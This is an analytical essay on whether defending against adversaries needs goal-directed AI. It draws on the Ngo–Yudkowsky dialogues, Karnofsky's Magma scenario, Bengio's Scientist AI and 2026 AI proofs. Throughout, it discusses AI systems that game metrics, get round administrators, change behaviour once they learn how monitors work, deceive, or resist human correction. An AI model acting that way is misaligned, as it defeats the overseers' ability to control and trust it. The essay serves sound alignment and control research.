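# Whether protecting the world against opponents requires goal-directed AI, even if research does not

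## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the outcomes their developers intend. A recurring hope in the field is that an advanced AI could do its most valuable work safely by producing a proof, a drug or a design and then stopping. The views of several writers combine into an argument that this approach may work for inventing a protective technology but not for protecting anyone with it. Using the technology against people or AIs who resist takes strategy, and good enough strategy may require an AI that pursues goals.

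Suppose a company builds an AI that finds flaws in software. An engineer gives it the code of a web browser, and it returns a list of the places where an intruder could get in, with a repair for each. Its job ends when the list is complete. Now suppose someone has to keep the world's software safe for two years from attackers who respond to every fix. Each published repair shows the attackers where a flaw was, so they race to reach the machines whose owners have not installed it. When browsers become hard to break into, they turn to hospital equipment, or to the one volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of others rely on. After some months they have their own flaw-finding AI. For as long as the attacks continue, someone on the defending side has to decide what to repair first, which repairs to keep quiet until most machines have them, and what to do when the attackers change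 course again.

### Tools, goals and horizons

A *tool-like AI* returns an answer, design or prediction when someone asks for it, and takes no further steps to bring about an outcome. A *goal-directed AI* chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some outcome, and changes them when something threatens that outcome. A route planner is tool-like. It may compare thousands of routes before it displays one, but if the driver ignores the result, the program does nothing. A chess engine in a match is goal-directed. It picks each move because its search predicts that the move leads towards a win, and when the opponent spoils one line of play, it finds another. The engine is also doing *adaptive planning*, which means making a plan of many steps and revising it as opponents and circumstances change.

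Whether an AI is a tool or an agent depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. The same chess engine is a tool when a player asks it to analyse last night's game. *AI may pursue goals* points out that turning a planning tool into an agent can be as simple as running it in a loop, with instructions to keep coming up with actions that make some goal more likely and to carry them out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew the line by a system's internal process. He used the term "agentic planning" for making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. A system that can only answer questions may still qualify if it arrives at its answers this way. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify merely by doing so, because generating a plan differs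 from selecting outputs that promote an objective.

By either standard, a chess engine plans against an opponent who is trying to beat it, yet nobody fears that it will seize power. The engine lacks what Carlsmith calls "strategic awareness", which requires models of the world broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. He counts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, as an agentic planner. He says its predecessor AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, since it models only the Go board.

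A software agent given the job of keeping a company's servers repaired may work for weeks, reading logs, writing and testing code, emailing an administrator who has not approved an update, and looking for another way if the administrator refuses. Its plans involve people and permissions as well as machines. A system's *horizon* is how far ahead in time its plans, or the rewards that shaped it in training, reach. The agent's horizon is longer than a chess engine's, which extends at most to the end of the game.

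An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues outcomes that the people responsible for it did not intend. Carlsmith uses the word only for unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives, which excludes ordinary malfunctions, such as the server agent wiping a disk because of a bug. The agent would be misaligned if its developers scored it on how few flaw reports stayed open and it learned to make reports hard to file. This is harder to fix than a bug because, when the administrators make filing easier, the agent may try to get round them as it would any other obstacle.

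### Advanced AI as a stock of services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that advanced AI has to take the form of one general-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described it as a growing collection of bounded services, AI systems that each perform a specified task with limited time, resources and authority. His standard example is a translation system, which might know more history, chemistry and psychology than any person but would use all of that knowledge to translate the text it was given, and then stop. The collection as a whole is general because one of its services is developing new services. It can also include agents with bounded tasks, and in a talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) gave a self-driving car as an example. For strategic decisions, he would have AI planners offer options and leave the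 choice to people. Drexler's report also separates basic AI research, which can run in a fast loop without interacting with the outside world, from "world-oriented applications", which he says bring a different range of concerns. He was writing about the development of AI rather than inventions in general, but his distinction is much like the one between finding flaws and defending software.

### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

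Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, drew the contrast between thinking and acting in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on Discord on 5 September 2021. They were discussing what the first very capable AI would have to do for humanity to survive. Ngo suggested that it could make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would mean working in an even more dangerous field than nanomachine engineering, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo asked why that field was so dangerous. It seemed safer to him because the work was broadly "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world".

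Yudkowsky answered that every AI output affects the world. If someone connects a powerful unaligned mind to outputs that can set off dangerous chains of events, labeling its work "intellectual" in the code comments makes no difference.

As a statement about outputs, this is plainly true, since even a route on a screen changes where people drive. But the planner need not have selected the route for its effect on the driver's behaviour. Drexler made this distinction exact for advice. Let *V(a)* be the value of the result if a client follows advice *a*, let *p(a)* be the chance that the client follows it, and, for simplicity, count rejected advice as worth nothing. If developers optimise an adviser for results, they select for high *p(a)* × *V(a)*, which the adviser can raise by manipulating the client. If they optimise it for results on the condition that the client follows the advice, they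 select for high *V(a)* alone, so manipulating the client into following the advice does not raise the adviser's score, even though the advice still affects the world.

That does not refute another part of Yudkowsky's answer. He was concerned with what a powerful mind has to think about while solving a problem, because solving some problems puts dangerous strategies within easy reach. The two men did not settle whether science itself needs goals.

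Ngo then restated his position in terms of training. He argued that systems that mostly learn to make predictions would, by default, lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, so an AI might understand the world much better than people do and yet be less of an agent. For example, an AI trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days might reason well over that span but forget what it was doing if left to run for a month. Yudkowsky agreed that limits of this kind were an obvious precaution, but doubted that they would hold reliably. He recalled a language model that was trained with a window of about 380 tokens (fragments of words) and later handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase.

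Yudkowsky made the most important remark for the argument a little later, when he said that the discussion kept returning to one question: "But what is it we do with the intelligence thus weakened?" He added that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Here he grants, at least for the moment, that a safe and narrow AI might be possible, and places the difficulty in how to use it.

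### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky proposed using advanced AI for a *pivotal act*, a single action that prevents others from later destroying the world with AI. He thought such an act was necessary because, even in his best case, the technology would spread beyond the first few actors within three months to two years.

His usual example is building self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train and run most large AI systems. He says he is not actually proposing this, because the machines would have to handle the complications of the open world, which would take far more alignment work than the easiest pivotal act he can think of. He uses the example to show how much power a pivotal act takes and how far any such act is from being politically acceptable, and he does not name the act he has in mind. In *AGI Ruin* (2022),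 a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, he calls burning all GPUs a mild overestimate of the power required.

Some people want the same result but object to the method. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* supports a large change of course by humanity as a whole, but opposes trying to achieve all of it through one act by one person, institution or AI system. It argues that an institution willing to carry out such an act has harmful side effects, which could outweigh the benefit or prevent the act altogether.

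Defending software for two years is not a pivotal act, because it takes thousands of separate actions by many parties and the attackers are still there at the end. An argument about protection in general therefore needs to claim only that some necessary protection has to work against opponents, not that a single act must save the world.

### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

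1. *The research premise.* AI can produce the protective invention without pursuing outcomes in the world.
2. *The deployment premise.* The invention protects no one until someone uses it against actors who resist.
3. *The adaptation premise.* Success against those actors takes adaptive planning over a long period.
4. *The substitution premise.* Neither people nor a collection of bounded services can supply that planning well enough.
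5. *The danger premise.* An AI that supplies the planning has the kind of goal-directedness that makes misalignment dangerous.

Therefore, protecting the world against opponents requires an AI that is goal-directed in the way that makes misalignment dangerous, even though inventing the means of protection does not.

The deployment and adaptation premises together imply that protection requires adaptive planning. The substitution premise adds that only a goal-directed AI can do that planning adequately, and the danger premise that such an AI is risky. The research premise supplies the final clause of the conclusion. The argument does not imply that the AI will be misaligned, or that misalignment would lead to catastrophe.

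The argument fails if any one of its premises is false, and the software example shows how each could be. The deployment premise would be false if the flaw-finder's repairs reached every machine before any attacker could respond, and left no holes, because there would then be no contest to plan for. The adaptation premise would be false if attackers did respond but a routine settled in advance, such as installing every repair overnight, was enough to stop them. The substitution premise would be false if the contest demanded real strategy but experienced security teams could supply it with the help of narrow AI tools. The danger premise would be false if an AI had to run the defence but its plans stayed as firmly inside computer networks as a chess engine's stay on the board, because the AI would then be goal-directed without being dangerous in the relevant way.

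Denying the research premise would defeat the conclusion as stated, because if finding the flaws already requires a dangerous goal-directed AI, research and protection no longer differ in that respect. But the danger would then arrive sooner, so the worry would remain. Only denying one of the other four premises could remove it.

This five-premise argument is a reconstruction, and no text found so far states all of it. The closest is *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky argues that weak, safe systems will not stop other developers from building dangerous ones, that people cannot solve the problem unaided because they face "other actors who don't want to be solved" at roughly their own level, and that an AI able to do the job cannot be safe simply by being weak. These claims cover the deployment and danger premises and the human half of the substitution premise. He does not rely on the research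 premise, because he thinks an AI able to engineer the nanomachines is already dangerous. He also does not state the adaptation premise. He uses opponents to explain why people need AI, and a pivotal act that worked as intended would give those opponents little chance to respond, whereas the attackers in the software example keep responding for years.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. He doubts that good AIs could hold off bad ones in many scenarios, partly because attack may be easier than defence and partly because people may not trust the good AIs enough. One of the few remedies he thinks might work is a friendly AI that does not submit to human correction.

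Ngo leans towards the research premise. Drexler accepts something like it but rejects the substitution premise, because he expects AI services, directed by people, to provide security even against hostile superintelligent agents. Yudkowsky asked readers of the 2021 exchange not to present any one point in it as his main idea, since what he says depends on what the other person doubts.

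## Can AI invent things without pursuing goals?

Ngo and Yudkowsky used mathematics to test the premise that research does not require goal-directed AI. The premise is easiest to defend there because a proof contains no instructions for people to follow, and a computer can check it line by line. If an AI needs dangerous goals even to find proofs, it presumably needs them to design vaccines or secure software as well. Otherwise, the remaining question is how much of science resembles mathematics.

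### Ngo's mathematician

Ngo imagined a training process in which one side sets theorems and an AI learns to prove them. He expected the AI to become far better than any person at proving theorems without acquiring goals about anything else.

One reason was that humans are a misleading guide to AI. Evolution shaped human brains for surviving and for getting ahead in a tribe, and hardly at all for science. Each person also has to relearn what their parents already knew, which favours minds that can cope alone with new situations. Neural networks are trained differently in both respects. Ngo concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He also cited GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could do some reasoning while showing little agency. But he said he would be much less optimistic if developers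 could get reasoning out of language models only by first training them to act in complex environments.

He applied the same thinking to alignment research in a summary he wrote three days after the first conversation. He predicted that AIs would be far better than people at understanding the world, and at narrower jobs such as alignment research, before they were far better at seeking power. He thought research required less agency, by which he roughly meant large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

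### Yudkowsky's red and blue cars

Yudkowsky answered that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but could not drive blue ones after a few alterations. Training that finds a good way to drive red cars also finds a good way to drive blue ones, even if it never includes a blue car. By analogy, he thought proving theorems and taking over the world had more in common than Ngo supposed. Hard problems break into many smaller ones, and training is likely to find general problem-solving patterns before it finds a separate trick for each. Human mathematicians choose intermediate results to aim for on the way to a theorem, using brains that evolved to chip handaxes and deal with other people.

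Yudkowsky also thought Ngo's estimates had a predictable bias, because anyone who does not know what two abilities have in common will imagine that one can easily exist without the other. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite error, since people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

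Yudkowsky then conceded that if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the *abc conjecture*, there would be a plausible, though uncertain, way to save the world. The conjecture is, roughly, that when whole numbers with no common factor satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, *c* is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. He said developers could try to build a "shallow mind" that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns through self-play, and whose broad memory and deep search would make up for its lack of understanding. An outer program like AlphaZero's would have to direct the search, but it might not need to reflect on itself.

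He thought no such bargain was available, and he saw three steps between proving theorems and doing science. First, people have to read and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. Second, the AI has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. Third, on many views of science, it has to devise experiments, which means searching for setups whose results would distinguish between hypotheses.

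Ngo saw these as matters of degree. He said that some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and that results from the Large Hadron Collider are a very different kind of input from the sights and sounds that reach a body moving through the world. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only analysed observations it had no part in producing would be less dangerous than one that ran experiments. But he did not accept that an AI needs only a little of the relevant ability to act in the world a little. He said that asking for one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been much like asking for a hundred million, because both would require the same underlying facilities.

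Alignment research resembled the *abc* conjecture even less, and Yudkowsky had already ranked it as more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. When Ngo called alignment a particularly hard example of a scientific problem, Yudkowsky rejected the description, except in the sense that alignment "has science in it at all".

The car analogy is about what a system could do, while the research premise is about what it tries to do. Yudkowsky said that an AI which drives only red cars may never drive a blue one, but he worried about how little would have to change for it to do so. Even if he is right about abilities, an AI could still invent something without pursuing outcomes in the world. But a small change would then be enough to make it pursue them, and its developers might make that change without noticing.

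### The search for plans

Ngo next proposed a planner that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to write. If it chose the ones that would work best, he argued, it would hardly matter who carried them out. A superintelligence that designs nanomachines would be no safer if a person retyped its DNA sequences into an email to the laboratory. To avoid suggesting a scheming mind, he described a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no desires, but it is still dangerous because some of those outputs would also kill the people who built it.

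*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, applies this idea to medicine. It describes a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by its chance of working. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any aim. Most ways of acquiring resources are hostile to human values, because those values are complicated and only quite specific plans respect them. This is true before anyone chooses a plan, so an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) faces the same problem as an agent. Its user could read the plans and reject the bad ones, but might not recognise a bad plan and would have to read a great many to find a good one.

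In a comment on the dialogue, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time but clearly fails for chess, so he asked what makes curing cancer different. He was asking about the first AI able to do each task, since everyone in the discussion agreed that an arbitrarily powerful one would be dangerous. Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world, and guessed that a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis but not found the company.

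A task's isolation from the world explains more than its difficulty. A chess program chooses among legal moves, and a theorem prover produces text that a checker accepts or rejects, so the worst either can return is a losing move or a failed proof. A plan for curing cancer could include anything a person can be told to do, including something harmful. How developers score the plans also matters. Drexler's scoring rule removes an adviser's reason to manipulate its client, but if the score counts only cancers cured, a plan that harms people can still score highest.

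Yudkowsky conceded that a planner that considered only imaginary situations would be noticeably less dangerous. But he added that anyone could make it dangerous again by giving it a description of the real situation.

### The proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. AI systems made two advances on the hypothesis in 2026, and the human role differed greatly between the two.

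In August, Anthropic's AI model Claude raised the proportion of these zeros known to obey the hypothesis. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself vet its approaches. The staff overseeing the run did little more than encourage it with messages such as "keep going". Anthropic says that once Claude had a result, it had its subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples, download 54 papers to check whether the result was new, and prove it again from scratch. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Two of the company's mathematicians then did so, and a third employee worked with Claude on a machine-checked version.

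Claude and Levent Alpöge, one of those two mathematicians, proved the full hypothesis together, and Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his account and dates the steps that led to the proof from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the work to a part of the real problem where the same combination might work. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

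Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how to check a proof this long without reading it. He first set out the five final theorems as they appear in Lean and explained why they amount to the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation, since a valid proof of some other statement would not help. He scanned the files for anything that could bring in an unproved assumption. A computer then compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms the theorems depend on (only Lean's three standard ones), and ran everything through the small core program that accepts or rejects each step.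 A second core program, written independently by other people, checked the 1.5 million declarations the theorems rely on. All these checks had finished without an error by 21 November.

Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they understood why. Rubinstein's draft guide of 22 November, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

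The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed less help from people. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Cleverer methods reduce the number, but according to the hypothesis the running time must still grow at least as fast as 2^(*δn*) for some fixed *δ* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's AI disproved this in October with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. An algorithm is closer to an invention than a theorem about primes is, because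 people can run it, but it does nothing until someone runs it.

### What the proofs reveal about goals

Ngo has been right so far about the order of events. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, and it has not taken over the world. Williams recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. The real proof did not require that. This is evidence that the first AI to do a very hard task need not seize resources to do it, but it is weaker evidence about later systems that would be better at seizing them.

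The systems themselves look less like the one Ngo pictured, a mind that "perhaps only understands maths", or maths and some other sciences. Claude is a general model that also writes software, and Anthropic's models have found attacks on encryption schemes. Ngo's condition about training has also become harder to satisfy. The strongest models now learn much of their reasoning by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching a result, and in part of that training they act through tools.

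The August run was also goal-directed in the sense defined earlier. Claude chose steps because it expected them to lead to a result, and 650 times it abandoned them when they did not. Yudkowsky had said that people do mathematics this way. But Claude was aiming at a piece of mathematics, and it did little in the rest of the world beyond downloading papers and suggesting a reviewer. The research premise still holds if "outcomes in the world" excludes finding a proof. These results do not support the stronger claim that the work needs no goals at all.

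We also can't assume that such systems will lose track of their task if they run for a week or a month, as Ngo suggested an AI scientist might. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude spent 11 days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, with limited human guidance. Other major results have taken less time. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) puts one effort by OpenAI's agents at 88 hours, though that effort built on years of human research.

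Yudkowsky's "shallow mind" doesn't describe Claude any better. On 7 December Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the *abc* conjecture as well. Lausson (2026) reports in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »* that Alpöge posted 41 files, none of which contains a proof. If the proof holds up, AI will have done what Yudkowsky thought memorised patterns might achieve, but the system involved does far more in mathematics than match patterns.

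In a later conversation from the same series, Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to finding a prediction they disagreed on. Ngo argued that AI without much general intelligence should become better at research than most people. He thought it would be odd for its abilities to stop in the narrow gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected they would stop below the level of an ordinary person. AI is now well past that level in mathematics, but Yudkowsky can reply that Claude has a good deal of general intelligence. The two men had not agreed on how to measure general intelligence, so the same mathematical proof is consistent with both views.

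In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that may be able to go further. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the models' ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models will struggle to plan a wedding.

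Someone who only wants to use the proof can ignore most of this. Even if Claude had been secretly hostile, the theorem would still be true, because the checking programs' results don't depend on who wrote the proof or why. But checking the proof would not reveal what else an agent did during an 11-day run with internet access. This kind of check also requires an exact definition of success in advance, which is possible for few protective technologies. For example, engineers can test whether a software repair blocks a known attack, but not whether it will block every future attack, and a vaccine has to be tested in people.

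### AI agents as alignment researchers

Alignment research is the inventive work Ngo most wanted from AI, and AI agents have begun to do it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), agents at Anthropic worked on ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

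This supports Ngo's view that such research does not have to wait for an AI capable of taking power. But researchers already knew how to measure each failure, so the agents, much like mathematicians, could check whether a method worked and then try another. The hardest part of alignment cannot be scored this way, because a method that makes a small model more honest might only teach a more capable one to hide its dishonesty better, and both could get the same score.

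Where no measurement exists, someone has to judge which ideas are promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that skill by asking AI models to choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five percentage points, so the best model was about two standard errors above chance. Wang (2026) repeated the test on newer models in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one below it.

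If people match the experts' labels only about three times in four, even good judges of safety research will often disagree with each other, so human approval is a much weaker filter than Lean. In 2021, Ngo guessed that one of Yudkowsky's objections was that people who train a planner by rating its plans may get plans that earn high ratings instead of plans that work. The weaker the judges, the more a plan's rating can differ from how well it works. The AI's goals do matter for this kind of invention, because a misaligned AI could hand over a flawed alignment method that looked excellent, and its users would have no equivalent of Lean to catch the flaw.

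### An AI scientist without goals

If no one can fully check a system's output, another option is to build a system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called *Scientist AI*, which would aim to explain the world rather than change it as an agent does.

It has two parts. The first is a *world model*, which generates theories to explain the data it has received and gives each one a probability. The second is an *inference machine*, which answers questions by using all the theories at once, weighted by how probable they are:

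P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system weights each theory's prediction by the probability that the theory is true, then adds the results. Suppose the data make one theory of a disease 70% probable and its only rival 30%. A drug would work with probability 0.9 if the first theory is true and 0.2 if the second is. The system would then report the drug's chance of working as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69, whether or not anyone will be pleased with that number.

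Bengio and colleagues rely on several features to keep the Scientist AI from having goals. Its training objective is fixed and does not depend on interaction with the real world, so the system gains nothing by influencing events. The objective also has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with current systems, which in some experiments have become more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. Users can also ask about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect. Otherwise, an election forecast could come true by changing how people vote.

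They also argue that designing experiments, the stage of science Yudkowsky singled out, does not require agents. A researcher could ask how likely each possible result would be under each theory, then run the experiment whose results would best distinguish between the theories. The researcher would still be searching for an effective plan, with the system's help, but the search would be for information.

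The proposal resembles the two cases that Yudkowsky had agreed were less dangerous: the AI that studies data it did not produce and the planner that considers only imaginary situations. His reply to the second case also applies here. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking what to do to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, feeding in the result and asking again. They would use technical safeguards, security and law to prevent this. So even if the design works, whether the system pursues goals depends partly on how people use it, as it does with a chess engine.

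Ngo compared a system that only predicts to the visual cortex, which recognises objects without planning anything. Yudkowsky agreed with the description but noted that no animal consists entirely of a visual cortex. No one yet knows whether a machine like that could do outstanding science. The paper by Bengio and colleagues is a research plan. They note that computing the exact probabilities may in general require enormous resources, and propose to start with less ambitious versions and work towards the full design. Agents produced the 2026 results in mathematics and alignment described above, so those results are not evidence that a Scientist AI could have matched them.

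Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes various kinds of harm, and would block it if the risk exceeded a limit that people had set. For the agent looking after a company's servers, that might mean stopping an update that could shut down a hospital's equipment. This is less demanding than replacing the agent, because the Scientist AI only has to assess plans and never has to think of them. But its estimates have to stay accurate on unusual plans, because an agent that tries proposals until one passes will tend to find cases where the estimate of harm is too low. Defenders would also still need people or agents to work out what to do after a plan is rejected, because the guardrail doesn't supply a better one.

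## Must a protective invention still be deployed against opponents?

The deployment premise is that whoever uses a protective invention will face people or AIs who resist. Yudkowsky's argument for this starts from a deadline.

### Three months to two years

Yudkowsky's call for a pivotal act is based on this deadline. In his first conversation with Ngo, he said there would be, at best, three months to two years before AGI (artificial general intelligence) spread beyond its first few developers. Until then, he said, those few could all decide not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. Afterwards, too many people would have the code, and one of them would turn up its "intelligence dial". He reasoned that preventing this must take superhuman intelligence, because otherwise people could do it now, and he knew of no way they could.

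Useful knowledge alone would not meet the deadline. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* warns against stretching the term "pivotal act" to cover anything that does some good. One of its examples of a useful but non-pivotal invention is an oracle that reports whether a mathematical statement is provable from the standard axioms. The oracle would advance mathematics, but it would not stop a careless developer who has the code from using it.

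The opponents in this argument need not be hostile. A company that believes its AI is safe could cause the catastrophe, and it would resist only if someone tried to stop it. Stopping it may also be unnecessary, because if an AI invented an alignment method that cost little and made products more reliable, most developers would adopt it voluntarily. The deadline argument therefore assumes that at least one developer will ignore whatever safe method exists, and that one is enough to cause the catastrophe. That is plausible once many people have the code, and an alignment method would not stop someone who wants to cause harm.

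### Karnofsky's three phases

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a scenario with a similar period. A company called Magma expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year. It then has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. A monitoring body called IAIA, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, tracks AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. It could be anything from a charity to a treaty-backed agency. Karnofsky assumes both organisations mean well and trust each other. Magma has to weigh the risk that its own AI will seize control against the risk that a less careful developer will deploy one first.

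Phase 1 lasts until Magma has AI that is both powerful and reliably aligned. Magma spends most of its effort on alignment. It also publishes evidence about the danger and trains other companies to reduce it. Nobody has much reason to resist this work. Magma's security staff do have opponents, since hackers may try to steal the AI and the AI itself may try to escape. Magma also bargains with rival companies, perhaps offering a merger or equity to reduce their pressure to race. IAIA inspects projects, endorses careful companies and presses for penalties against the rest, so its opponents are companies with something to hide. Both organisations must be selective about what they share, because advice on making AI safe often reveals how to make it powerful.

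In Phase 2 Magma has its safe AI, but other people may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma uses its systems to repair security flaws and to search its data for signs of misaligned AI. It also sells ordinary products, partly to make it harder for dangerous AIs to earn money. IAIA may require companies to let "monitor AIs" watch their systems. Nearly all of this work is done against an opponent, and a misaligned AI that learns how the monitors work can change its behaviour. Magma also has to keep improving its AI to stay ahead. Karnofsky notes that the episode could therefore last longer than two years. Unlike Yudkowsky's developer, who has to end the danger before time runs out, Karnofsky's Magma gains time by holding its lead.

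Karnofsky gives three ways this could fail. Alignment methods may stop working as AI becomes more capable, attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous AIs defeat many safe ones, or careless developers may outspend Magma. IAIA might then urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. He can imagine Magma and IAIA arguing for using, as a last resort, an AI with a real chance of catastrophic misalignment, if the alternative is to let others deploy worse ones.

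Phase 3 begins when there is little risk that anyone will deploy misaligned AI. The remaining opponents are people, including governments that might use well-aligned AI to take power from others. Magma might support a coalition it trusts, and IAIA might try to broker a settlement between the powers.

In this scenario the invention, an aligned and powerful AI, arrives at the end of Phase 1, and most of the struggle comes afterwards, as the deployment premise predicts. But the more Magma achieves in Phase 1 through evidence, training and deals, the fewer reckless developers it will face in Phase 2.

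### Barak's doubts about an AI scientist

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that invention will be finished before deployment begins. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he considers a plan to build an AI expert in AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy AGI. The plan is attractive because research is narrower than the full range of work an AGI might do and gives attackers fewer ways in.

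His first objection is that there will be no gap in which to carry out the plan. AI is far better at some tasks than others, industries adopt it at different speeds, and many companies in many countries are building it. He expects people to recognise the arrival of AGI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, he argues, AI will already be doing work in which it could cause great harm. This fits later events, since Anthropic was already selling models that write software when its agents reduced ten alignment failures in 2026.

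Barak also expects no single insight to solve the problem. He compares AI safety to computer security, where defenders rely on many overlapping layers and on infrastructure built in advance. Finding software flaws, for example, helps little without a way to send out digitally signed repairs. Adoption is also slow. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, an algorithm that produces a short fingerprint of a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. A reader of the essay objected that an AI scientist might produce many insights instead of one. That is a fair objection to the word "single", but it doesn't answer the MD5 example, because better algorithms were available throughout. Inertia delayed the switch more than resistance did, so the example supports only the claim that an invention has to be put to use.

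The third objection is that the research itself is exposed to opponents. An AI scientist has to browse the web, learn from data gathered from many sources and import other people's software, and an attacker could plant something harmful in any of these. This weakens the idea that opponents appear only after the invention is finished. The AI scientist has to ignore planted instructions, but it can do that without pursuing any outcome in the world, so the objection doesn't show that it needs a strategy of its own.

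Barak would commit a fixed, sufficiently large share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at every stage, instead of using AI for safety first and for profit later.

### Inventions that need little strategy

Some inventions do protect people with little need to outwit an opponent. Most measles vaccines still descend from a virus that researchers isolated in 1954. Health workers have to plan how to reach people, and sometimes how to persuade them, but the virus is not an opponent that can learn their plans and work around them. They would face such an opponent if a laboratory engineered a virus to escape the vaccine.

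A verified program comes with a proof that it will never do certain things, whatever input a clever attacker gives it. The proof assumes that the hardware works as designed, and an attack called Rowhammer breaks that assumption. By repeatedly accessing the same rows of computer memory, an attacker's program can change data in neighbouring rows. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one reader argued that engineers can block this too, with a device that runs only code nobody can modify, accepts very little input, and compares the results of three separate computers. Another reader accepted that a machine that only plays noughts and crosses could be unhackable, but doubted that a program that looks for rogue AIs could be. Such a program has to process complicated data from unsafe systems and install frequent updates, and an attacker could exploit either.

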